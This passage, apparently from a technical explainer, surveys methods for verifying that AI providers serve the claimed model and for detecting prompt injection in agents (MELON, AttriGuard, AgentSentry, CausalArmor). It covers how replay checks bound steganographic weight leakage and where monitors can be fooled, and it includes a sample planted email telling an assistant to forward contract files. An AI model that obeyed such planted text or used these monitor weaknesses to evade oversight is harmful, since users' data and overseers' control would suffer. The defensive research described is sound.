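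Averaging can also hide a rare fault. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the top two. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the bug. When they set every gap below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaged what remained, they could perfectly separate buggy output from normal output with 10,000 tokens. They recommend computing several such summaries at once, since each takes almost no extra computation once the copy has produced its scores.

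One of these summaries can be how improbable each returned token was according to the copy, which doesn't require the seed. This measure detected the small temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B. But it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect compressed weights, and a provider that knows about it can adapt its outputs to pass. Using the seed gives the provider much less freedom to do this, because the seed determines one expected token at each position.

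The company also has to decide which responses to score together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that no grouping suits every threat. If one faulty server handles 1% of the assistant's traffic, its gaps will barely change the average over all responses, but they will stand out in an average for that server.

### Getting the seed and settings right

Replay only works if the monitor reproduces the sampling procedure exactly. Ollama, a program for running models locally, sometimes skips the random draw when only one candidate token is left. A copy that makes the draw anyway uses the wrong noise from then on. The monitor also needs a record of how each token was produced if the system uses speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues proposed a method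 for this case but did not test it.

At temperature zero there is no noise, so the monitor only has to check whether the provider returned the token with the highest score. A customer can do this with any open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download). In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services running Llama-3.1-8B and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was between the scores of the researchers' own uncompressed model and a version with 8-bit working memory, which fits what Groq advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of a model with 8-bit weights, also as advertised.

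Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with older default instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A large gap therefore shows that the provider's specification differs from the monitor's, and the monitor's may be out of date. A provider could also pass at temperature zero and treat other requests differently, so the company can check everyday traffic only if the provider shares its seeds.

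### Comparing internal activity

A returned token carries little information about the calculation behind it. If a compressed model picks the expected token, Token-DiFR gives a gap of zero, even though the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, were different. Activation-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, compares those activations.

For each token, the model computes a long list of activations $a$, with at least 4,096 entries in modern models. Sending the full list with every token would be far too much data. The provider and the monitor therefore use a shared random matrix $P$ to compress it to a much shorter list, of between 2 and 32 numbers in the main tests. The provider sends $f = Pa$ as a fingerprint. The monitor runs the trusted copy on the same text, obtains its own activations $\hat a$, and computes the distance

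$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

Random compression of this kind roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart too.

The fingerprints are much more sensitive than the tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, compared with 300 for Token-DiFR. Sixteen tokens were enough to detect 8-bit working memory. The monitor doesn't need the sampling seed, but the provider has to change its software to save and send the fingerprints.

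TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) is an earlier method of the same kind. The provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. TOPLOC used a single threshold for all models, which was too coarse to detect compressed weights, so Karvonen and colleagues replaced the threshold with a trained classifier. They then compared how much data TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR need to detect 8-bit working memory with an AUC of 0.999. For Llama-3.1-8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mismatched chips, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

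Neither method can show that the model wrote the text. The activations depend on the text that went through the model, not on where it came from. If an employee typed a reply by hand and somebody ran it through the correct model, the fingerprints would still be valid. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". Their results support this. At false-positive rates below 1%, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or a changed temperature, which affect only sampling.

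Still, fingerprints remove the main financial reason to cheat. A provider has to run the correct model on every token to produce valid ones, so generating the text with a cheaper model would save nothing. Fingerprints therefore work well against a provider cutting costs but poorly against somebody who wants to change the text. For critical uses, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining them with Token-DiFR, which does check the sampling.

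### Limiting what a compromised server can hide

Replay can also limit how fast a compromised server leaks secrets, such as the model's weights, through its choice of tokens. Hiding information in ordinary-looking text this way is called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025) calculates how much information could fit into answers that pass the replay check, rather than trying to recognise the hidden message.

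If the monitor accepts any of $n$ tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A position where it accepts only the expected token carries nothing. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and an unchecked choice from the whole vocabulary allows about 16. The limit for a response is the sum of the limits at its positions.

In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of positions were close enough to a tie for rounding to change the token. A 1,000-token response in which 980 positions allow one token and 20 allow two can carry at most 20 bits, compared with about 16,000 without the check.

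Measured limits are looser than this, because a monitor has to allow some odd tokens to keep false alarms down. About 0.1% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B sampled correctly got the worst possible score under the researchers' first rule, so the researchers added a check on the token's rank in the copy's predictions before the noise is added. With a cutoff of 8, for example, an unlikely token counts as dangerous if it ranks outside the top 8 and as only suspicious if it ranks inside, where it can carry at most three bits.

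With 500 prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens, the best settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry. Stealing a model this way would therefore take at least 200 times as long. In the paper's example, a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The bound is a worst case for the defender, and the researchers expect real leaks to be much smaller.

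The paper gives the false-positive rate for this bound as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The difference matters because the rate is per token. If false alarms were independent, a 0.01% rate would produce at least one in about 5% of normal 500-token responses, and a 1% rate would produce at least one in more than 99% of them. The anytime-valid test in the previous section avoids much of this problem by accumulating evidence over many responses.

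The bound also depends on several conditions outside the model:

- The machine that does the replay runs the correct code, and the attacker doesn't control it.
- A tamper-evident log records every input, output and seed, and nothing leaves the data centre without an entry.
- The attacker can't predict which responses the monitor will check.
- The attacker can't choose or bias the random draws.
- The attacker has no other channel, such as the timing of the answers.

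The third condition lets the monitor check a random sample instead of every message. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If each message is only faintly suspicious, the monitor might need at least 100 of them, which takes a sample of 12,460 for the same 99% chance.

### Replaying every bit exactly

All the methods so far tolerate small differences, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If the copy could reproduce the provider's arithmetic exactly, the monitor would need no tolerance and no calibrated threshold. *IMMACULATE* (February 2026), an auditing method, treats exact reproduction as infeasible and accepts deviations up to a limit. Four months later, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that exact reproduction is often feasible with ordinary serving software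 if the monitor knows enough about the original run.

The argument starts from Thinking Machines' earlier observation that a chip gives the same answer, to the last bit, each time it multiplies the same two matrices. The answer changes only with the order of addition, which depends on the chip's design, the software version and the batch size. Someone who knows all three can repeat the additions in the same order.

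The one real exception is atomic operations, in which different parts of the chip add their results to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order of the additions depends on tiny differences in timing, so nobody can reproduce it. Cankaya found these operations only in certain routines that unpack weights stored as compressed integers. With the same compressed format, Qwen3-8B gave identical results using one such routine and varying results using another.

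For serving software that avoids these operations, the provider has to record five things:

1. the exact type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that the server uses
3. how the server divides the model between chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the response
4. the versions of all the software, and any custom code
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step.

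Only the last item changes from moment to moment, and it usually adds one whole number per step. Servers that read some prompts while writing other responses in the same batch must also record each sequence's length and whether it was being read or written. This list covers the calculation of the scores, but the monitor also needs the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed to check the choice of tokens.

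With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical results, even on different physical chips of the same type at two cloud companies. The number of other customers' requests affected the result, but their content never did. One major update to Nvidia's libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while a minor update changed nothing.

The monitor can use different chips from the system it checks. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. For some functions, the chips use approximations that differ slightly from the standard ones, so Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible input, which took a 4-gigabyte table for one function. Most tests covered separate parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, but Cankaya also validated a run through the whole model. In a test of the most complicated part at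 a length of 4,000 tokens, the program matched the real chip on all 71 million values compared.

Such a match means the rounding errors can serve as a signature of the hardware and software, so a provider that misreports its chip or software version will usually fail the check. The signature isn't unique, however. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five requests, sometimes gave the same result.

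The work has only covered running models on Nvidia chips, not training them. The imitation doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type, although repeated runs of several of them on real chips did match. Because replay must match exactly, any gap in the records can also cause a false alarm. The four mismatches out of 20 in *Seal, Then Sample* show that a fixed model and input are not enough on their own to guarantee a match.

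A provider can simplify the record by making its results independent of the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program that does this by always adding numbers in the same order. Cankaya puts the slowdown from Thinking Machines' version at about 20%, but notes that DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own. *LLM-42* (2026) instead has the server generate tokens quickly, check them with a reproducible calculation, and recompute any that differ. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes the chip type and all the software in advance, so that checking a response means testing whether two files are identical. A batch-independent system has a drawback for an inspector looking for unreported work on the same server, because its outputs no longer reveal the batch size.

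Exact replay is expensive on ordinary processors, though far cheaper than a cryptographic proof, which took about 13.9 hours for one run of a 70-billion-parameter model in *Seal, Then Sample*. A random sample keeps the cost down. If a share $p$ of responses is false and the monitor replays $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 0.1% of responses are false, replaying 3,200 randomly chosen responses gives a 96% chance of including at least one false one. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors running continuously could do enough replays for strong assurance, however much traffic the provider handles. Suppose tampered serving software altered 100 of the email assistant's 1,000,000 responses that month. Then 3,200 replays would have a 27% chance of including at least one altered response, and the company would need about 32,000 replays to reach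 96%.

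## Testing whether the model behind an interface has changed

Customers of a closed model can't use replay. If the email assistant runs on such a model, the monitor can only send questions and read the answers. It can still detect a change by asking the same question many times, because two models are unlikely to have exactly the same pattern of answers.

These habits show up even in answers to trivial questions. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. GPT-4o mostly chose 42, 37 and 57; Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47; Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53; and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time.

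A single answer of 47 would prove little. The monitor therefore collects one set of answers from the reference and another from the live service, and tests whether one distribution could have produced both. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Suppose it asks each of them for a random number 20 times (the counts are invented):

| Answer | Reference | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 2 |
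| 37 | 5 | 5 |
| 57 | 3 | 3 |
| 47 | 0 | 10 |

One way to measure the difference between the two sets of answers is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. The shares differ by 0.5 for 42 and by 0.5 for 47, so the distance is 0.5. Identical shares would give 0, and two sets with no answer in common would give 1.

Two sets of answers from the same model would also differ somewhat. The monitor can estimate how much with a permutation test, which pools all 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter which set an answer came from, so the real distance should be similar to those from the random splits. Here the p-value, the share of splits with a distance of 0.5 or more, is only about 1.1%. A monitor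 with a 5% false-positive rate would report a change, but one with a 1% rate narrowly would not. The company could resolve this by collecting more answers, each only a token or two long.

Comparing a reseller's answers with reference answers from the developer's official service can reveal that the reseller runs the wrong model. If the reference answers come from the live service itself, the test can detect only changes made after they were collected.

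### Early audits of commercial services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the two-sample idea to longer answers. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so counting identical ones is useless. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. If $k$ is that count, $P$ the reference and $Q$ the live service, the difference is

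$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}(P,P) + \overline{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\overline{k}(P,Q)$$

where the bars mean averages over pairs of answers, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. For example, if two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If one model wrote everything, it would be close to 0.

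The simulations used 25 prompts, with ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The test detected compressed weights and hidden watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-positive rate of 5%. It detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where the detection rate was about 75%.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints from the summer of 2024, which served four of Meta's Llama models through nine providers. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both full and half precision. Eleven failed, and some were further from the published weights than an entirely different model would have been. A large distance didn't always mean worse answers, since distance was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on a coding test.

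Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, found similar variation a year later. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it tested providers on 4,000 requests in November 2025 and compared them with its own service. One measure was whether a provider called a tool in the same cases as the official service. It combined the share of the provider's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of official calls that the provider made. The other was whether the calls had a valid format. These are some results for the K2-0905 version:

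| Provider | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls with a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

The official service agreed with itself only 84% of the time on average across repeated runs, so Moonshot AI accepted anything above 80%.

The results don't show that any provider swapped the model. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang produced valid calls only 76% and 73% of the time, and Moonshot AI advised providers to use newer versions and to force the output into the required format. Moonshot AI's 2026 follow-up, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traced many odd benchmark scores to incorrect settings for generating text.

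### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Testing whole answers every hour is expensive. At GPT-4.1's prices, Gao's test would cost about $146 a year for one endpoint, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their own method costs $0.14, but it needs an interface that returns the log probabilities of the top candidates for each token. About 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, offered this.

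The monitor sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These fluctuate slightly because of rounding, so the monitor repeats the request and averages the values for each candidate. The score is the mean absolute difference between these averages and the reference averages. Suppose three candidates averaged −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in the reference and average −0.26, −1.90 and −3.30 now. The score is (0.06 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.15, and the monitor uses a permutation test to check whether that is more than the usual fluctuation.

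Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by training the models further, adding noise to the weights or removing some of the weights. The method's average AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao's test and 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions. It could detect a single step of further training on one conversation. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of further training that changes the weights much less.

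They also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Nobody confirmed the changes, so the true false-positive rate is unknown. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those that declined said it makes changes regularly.

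### Questions on which two answers are tied

Most interfaces return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieved almost the same sensitivity from text alone by using border inputs, which are questions on which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model shifts nearly all the answers to one of those two tokens.

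If the leading token's score is higher than the other's by $d$, and no other token matters, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose a slight alteration of the model raises the gap by 0.02. The table shows how the leading token's probability changes on a border input, where the gap was 0, and on an ordinary question, where it was 1:

| Temperature | Border input | Ordinary question |
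|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 73.1% → 73.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | above 99.99% both times |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50% → 100% | 100% both times |

At temperature 1, the monitor would need more than 100,000 answers from each side of the change to detect it reliably, even on the border input. At 0.01 or below, a handful is often enough. On an ordinary question, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

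Exact ties should almost never occur, but because of rounding, the answer to a nearly tied question can vary even at temperature zero. The method, called B3IT, uses this to find border inputs:

1. The monitor sends many short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that get more than one answer.
2. It asks five of these questions 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers.
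3. At each later check, it asks each question three times and averages the total variation distances from the normal mix.

Using several questions reduces false alarms. If a question has two equally likely answers, three attempts will all give the same answer a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If the questions are independent, the chance of this happening on all five is only about 1 in 1,000.

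On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Gao's test, which also needs only text, reached 0.61 at that price even at temperature zero, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year. The claim that B3IT is 30 times cheaper is based on this comparison. When the alteration was a single step of further training, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76% of endpoints, or 78% if they let some models reason before answering. Two endpoints hid the reasoning, so the monitor had no access to the first token.

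For the actual monitoring, the researchers checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Border inputs revealed the change but could not have identified the new model, because a question that is tied for one model is usually not tied for another.

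### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner's method can also help identify the model. It uses ten questions, including requests for random numbers, colours, animals and cities, in four languages. Bruckner asked each of them up to 30 times on 165 models, at a total cost of $34.44. The answers form a fingerprint, and the distance between two fingerprints is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of answer shares $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, this is

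$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It also runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. For the 20 random numbers from each side in the first table, it is 0.39. In Bruckner's data, the median for a single question was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models. The 0.39 therefore looks much more like a comparison between different models.

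Using all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set a threshold at which the false-positive rate and the share of missed impostors were both 7.3%. Both rates rose to 10.6% with eight combinations and 23.3% with one. These tests compared answers collected over the same period. When the reference came from a different provider of the same model, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers supposedly serving the same model differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Bruckner doesn't treat this as proof of fraud, because updated or compressed weights could explain it.

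In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues reduced the battery to five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They compute a p-value for each question and combine them so that one strong difference can count even if the other questions show none. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test had high detection rates at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models for which they calculated this. Small changes to the settings could also produce a positive result when the model was the same, so the answers alone cannot distinguish a swapped model from a changed setting.

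Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a provider sends only 10% of requests to another model, the difference in answer shares is a tenth as large. *API-TAIL* detected substitution at this level with a few hundred requests and kept false alarms within its limit on 26 honest endpoints, but it needs a model running locally to score the answers.

### How a long conversation disturbs the tests

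These tests normally start a fresh conversation for each question. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) showed that they become unreliable when the conversation already contains text, especially from another model. A model that continues another model's conversation starts to imitate the other model's style. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing could tell that DeepSeek was not Claude Sonnet in 97% of DeepSeek's own conversations. This fell to 72% when DeepSeek took over a conversation that Sonnet had begun. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, it fell from 87% to 54%.

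Tian tested whether style was responsible by rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style while keeping their content. The continuation then moved towards the third model. The new model also wasn't simply copying, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's sequences of eight text units (roughly words) appeared in the earlier conversation.

Long conversations also change the answers of a model that nobody has altered. When Tian asked Gemma-27B for a random digit, it answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but after a long conversation it answered 7 in 77% of cases. A test using random-number questions and a threshold based on fresh conversations wrongly flagged Gemma as changed in every long conversation and Sonnet in 28% of them. Gao's test wrongly rejected each of the nine models Tian tried in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

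Both problems arise because the reply depends on the earlier conversation and the reference does not. Tian's solution, called LINEUP, is to give the reference the same conversation. At each turn it checks, the monitor sends the full history to the official model four times and scores all five replies by how much they resemble the claimed model's writing. If the live service runs that model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to finish in any of the five places. Leaving aside ties, the monitor calculates

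$$u = \frac{\text{number of reference replies that score lower} + V}{5}$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For the claimed model, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A low value means that the reply resembles the claimed model less than the official replies do.

One low value is weak evidence, since a genuine reply comes last one time in five. The monitor therefore adds up $-2\ln u$ over several turns. For four turns and a 5% false-positive rate, the alarm threshold is 15.5. Four last-place replies with $u = 0.1$ each give 18.4 and set off the alarm, while four middle-ranked replies with $u = 0.5$ give only 5.5.

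Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. LINEUP flagged 5.6% of 160 genuine conversations and caught 81% of conversations with a substitute after four turns. The 16 reference replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The company needs direct access to the official model and has to collect the references at about the same time as the replies it is checking. In an earlier run with references collected two to four days later, LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. A service that knows how the monitor scores replies can lower the detection rate.

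For routine checks, the company can avoid the problem by asking its canary questions (fixed questions with known normal answers) only in fresh conversations and comparing the answers with those from other fresh conversations. LINEUP is more useful for checking the model that handles the staff's real, longer exchanges.

### Lasting changes and single conversations

Canary questions work best for detecting changes that affect most requests for days or weeks, such as a substituted model, compressed weights or altered standing instructions. In 2025, for example, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions three times. Chauvin and colleagues report that two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The altered instructions would also have applied to a canary question sent through the same service, and its answer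 might have changed. A changed answer would not have revealed the cause, so Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap tests to decide when to run more thorough ones.

The same questions can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If 1% of requests go to a faulty server and the monitor asks 15 questions a day, the chance that any of them reaches that server on a given day is only 14%. Even if one does, a single odd answer might not set off the alarm. A service that recognises the test questions could also answer them correctly while treating other requests differently.

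The test can't detect planted instructions either, but for a different reason. The fake marketing email affects only the conversation where the assistant reads it. The monitor asks for its random number in a separate conversation, so the answer will be normal however many times it asks.

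## Rerunning an agent with altered input to find planted instructions

To detect a planted instruction, the monitor has to examine the conversation in which the assistant reads it. One way is to run the assistant twice, once with the user's request and the documents it has retrieved, and once with the same documents but the request hidden. If the assistant proposes the same action both times, it didn't need the request to do so, and the documents are probably the cause. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when the runs match, unlike in replay and canary tests, where a difference raises the alarm.

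Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a monitor on this idea. Let $R$ be the request, $D$ the retrieved documents and $A$ the next action. In an honest task, the request makes the action much more likely:

$$P(A \mid R, D) \gg P(A \mid D)$$

When a planted instruction has taken over the agent, the two probabilities are about equal. MELON takes one sample from each run and checks whether they match, instead of calculating the probabilities.

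### How MELON compares the two runs

The monitor repeats this procedure at each step of the task:

1. It puts everything the assistant has retrieved so far into one text. It leaves out the assistant's earlier actions and replaces the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
2. It gives this to the model and stores any tool calls the model proposes, without executing them.
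3. It compares each tool call the normal run proposes with every stored call.
4. If any pair is similar enough, it stops the task before the call goes out.

Simply deleting the user's request works less well, because the model then tends to treat the retrieved text as a series of examples and make up plausible tool calls. These calls can match what the user wanted, which causes a false alarm, or differ from what the planted instruction specified, which causes a miss.

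To match calls, the monitor turns each one into a short description. For an email it keeps only the recipient, because the wording varies from run to run. For a bank transfer it keeps the recipient and the amount, and for most other calls it keeps everything. An embedding model then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists $u$ and $v$, the similarity is

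$$\frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. MELON raises the alarm above 0.8, although thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 gave almost the same results.

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise the day's messages, check the dates against the calendar and send the summary to a manager. One of the messages contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the contract files to an outside address.

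| Step | Normal run proposes | Masked run proposes | Match with a stored call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the inbox | Nothing, as there are no documents yet | No |
| 2 | Look up dates in the calendar | Forward the files to the outside address | No |
| 3 | Send the summary to the manager | Nothing new | No, the recipients differ |
| 4 | Forward the files to the outside address | Nothing new | Yes, alarm |

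In the masked run, the agent has no employee's task to do, so it forwards the files immediately. In the normal run, it does the employee's work first and forwards the files two steps later than in the masked run. A monitor that compared only calls from the same step would miss the match.

The stored call at step 2 already shows that the inbox contains an instruction, but not that the assistant will obey it. Many planted instructions fail, and stopping the task for those would interrupt legitimate work unnecessarily.

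### What MELON catches and what it costs

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office assistants with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o and no defence, the most effective of four attack styles succeeded in 51% of cases. MELON reduced this to 0.95%. The rate was 1.75% without the stored calls, and 17% when the monitor compared whole responses instead of only tool calls.

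MELON reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 80% to 68%. Under the most effective attack, it reduced the share of users' tasks completed from 54% to 33%, partly because MELON ends a task when it flags an attack. The masked run also roughly doubles the number of model calls, though it can run alongside the normal one.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable", which refers to a version with many masked runs, each using a different neutral instruction, but the tests used only one masked run. If the average similarity is 0.3 for honest actions and the threshold is 0.5, the chance of a false alarm with 100 masked runs is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they all use the same model and documents. Averaging also cannot prevent a false alarm when most masked runs agree with an honest action.

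### Keeping the request and weakening the documents

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the comparison. Its second run keeps the user's request but rewrites any commands in the documents so that they no longer read as orders. For example, an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for sending it. An action the user asked for should still occur in the second run, so one that disappears suggests a planted instruction. In the running example, the assistant would still send the summary to the manager but would probably no longer forward the files.

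At each step, the second run starts from the actions the normal run took. Otherwise, small differences in planning would build up and cause false alarms. A tool call proposed by the normal run passes if the second run proposes the same tool with the same details. If only the details differ, a language model checks whether the call still fits the request.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten documents only for checking, because rewriting loses details that the assistant needs. When GPT-4.1-mini worked from rewritten documents all the time, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 71% to 62%.

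When He and colleagues protected four models this way, no attack in any of four styles succeeded on AgentDojo. Without protection, up to 33% had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers left out attacks that work only through the text of an answer, as well as tasks in which the user hands the decision to a document. Protected runs took about three times as long. Long tasks were harder because every legitimate call has to pass the comparison. On travel tasks, which could take 18 calls, the share that Llama 3.3 70B completed fell by roughly 20%.

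### AgentSentry's four reruns

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alters both the request and the documents. After each retrieval, the monitor saves the state of the task and compares up to four runs from that point, without executing anything the reruns propose. In the run that masks the request but keeps the original documents, the model must quote any passages that try to control the assistant. The monitor then deletes those passages to produce the cleaned documents for the runs with altered documents.

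These invented outcomes continue the running example from step 3:

| Request | Documents | Proposal at step 3 | Proposal at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Original | Send the summary to the manager | Forward the files |
| Masked | Original | Forward the files | Forward the files |
| Kept | Cleaned | Send the summary to the manager | Report that the task is done |
| Masked | Cleaned | Nothing | Nothing |

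A run scores 1 if it proposes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the request is the score with the request kept minus the score with it masked, using the original documents both times. This is 1 − 0 = 1 for the summary at step 3 and 1 − 1 = 0 for the forwarding at step 4. The effect of the documents is the score with the original documents minus the score with the cleaned ones, keeping the request both times. This is 1 − 1 = 0 for the summary and 1 − 0 = 1 for the forwarding. So the summary depends on the request, and the forwarding depends on the passages the monitor deleted.

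AgentSentry also checks that the deleted passages account for what the masked run does. At both steps, the masked run forwards the files when given the original documents and does nothing when given the cleaned ones, so the difference is 1. The main alarm rule requires both this difference and the effect of the documents to be positive, so it raises no alarm at step 3 but raises one at step 4. The fourth possible comparison, the effect of the request with cleaned documents, helps people analyse the case but doesn't affect the alarm.

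MELON uses only the two runs with the original documents, and AttriGuard uses only two runs with the request. Using all four can help when the masked and normal runs are at different points of the same attack. In one AgentDojo case, a user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry told the assistant to read the unread email, forward it and delete the evidence. The assistant looked up a contact and created the appointment, actions it still proposed when the monitor cleaned the documents. It then proposed reading the unread email. It did not propose exactly that action in the masked run, so a check for an exact match between the masked and normal runs would not have raised the alarm. But the proposal disappeared when the monitor cleaned the documents, and AgentSentry blocked it.

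Two further rules cover slower attacks. The first checks whether, over three steps, the agent's actions have come to depend less on the request and more on the documents. The second checks whether a consequential action from a recent masked run has now appeared in the normal run, much as MELON does with its stored calls.

After an alarm, the assistant continues from the cleaned documents, which accounts for much of the useful work AgentSentry preserves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this in 560 office attack cases with the model Qwen3-Max. The assistant completed 92% of users' tasks when it continued and 55% when they made it stop at the alarm, and no attacks succeeded in either setup.

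### Measuring the influence of each document

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measured influence as a number. Their monitor checks only consequential actions, such as sending, writing or paying. It removes the request and each document in turn and calculates how much less likely the proposed action becomes. If $Y$ is the action, $|Y|$ its length in tokens, and $C$ everything the assistant has read, the influence of item $X$ is

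$$\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \text{ without } X)}{|Y|}$$

Suppose the call that forwards the files is 20 tokens long and has a log probability of −6. Without the employee's request this falls to −7, and without the planted email it falls to −46. The influence of the request is then 1/20 = 0.05, and that of the email is 40/20 = 2. The monitor raises the alarm because the email has more influence than the request. For the summary to the manager, the request should have more influence than the email.

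Most closed models don't provide these probabilities, so a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them. It can score all the versions in one batch. After an alarm, another model cleans only the documents that influenced the action more than the request did. The monitor also hides the reasoning the assistant has written since reading those documents, because it may repeat the planted instruction. The assistant then chooses its action again.

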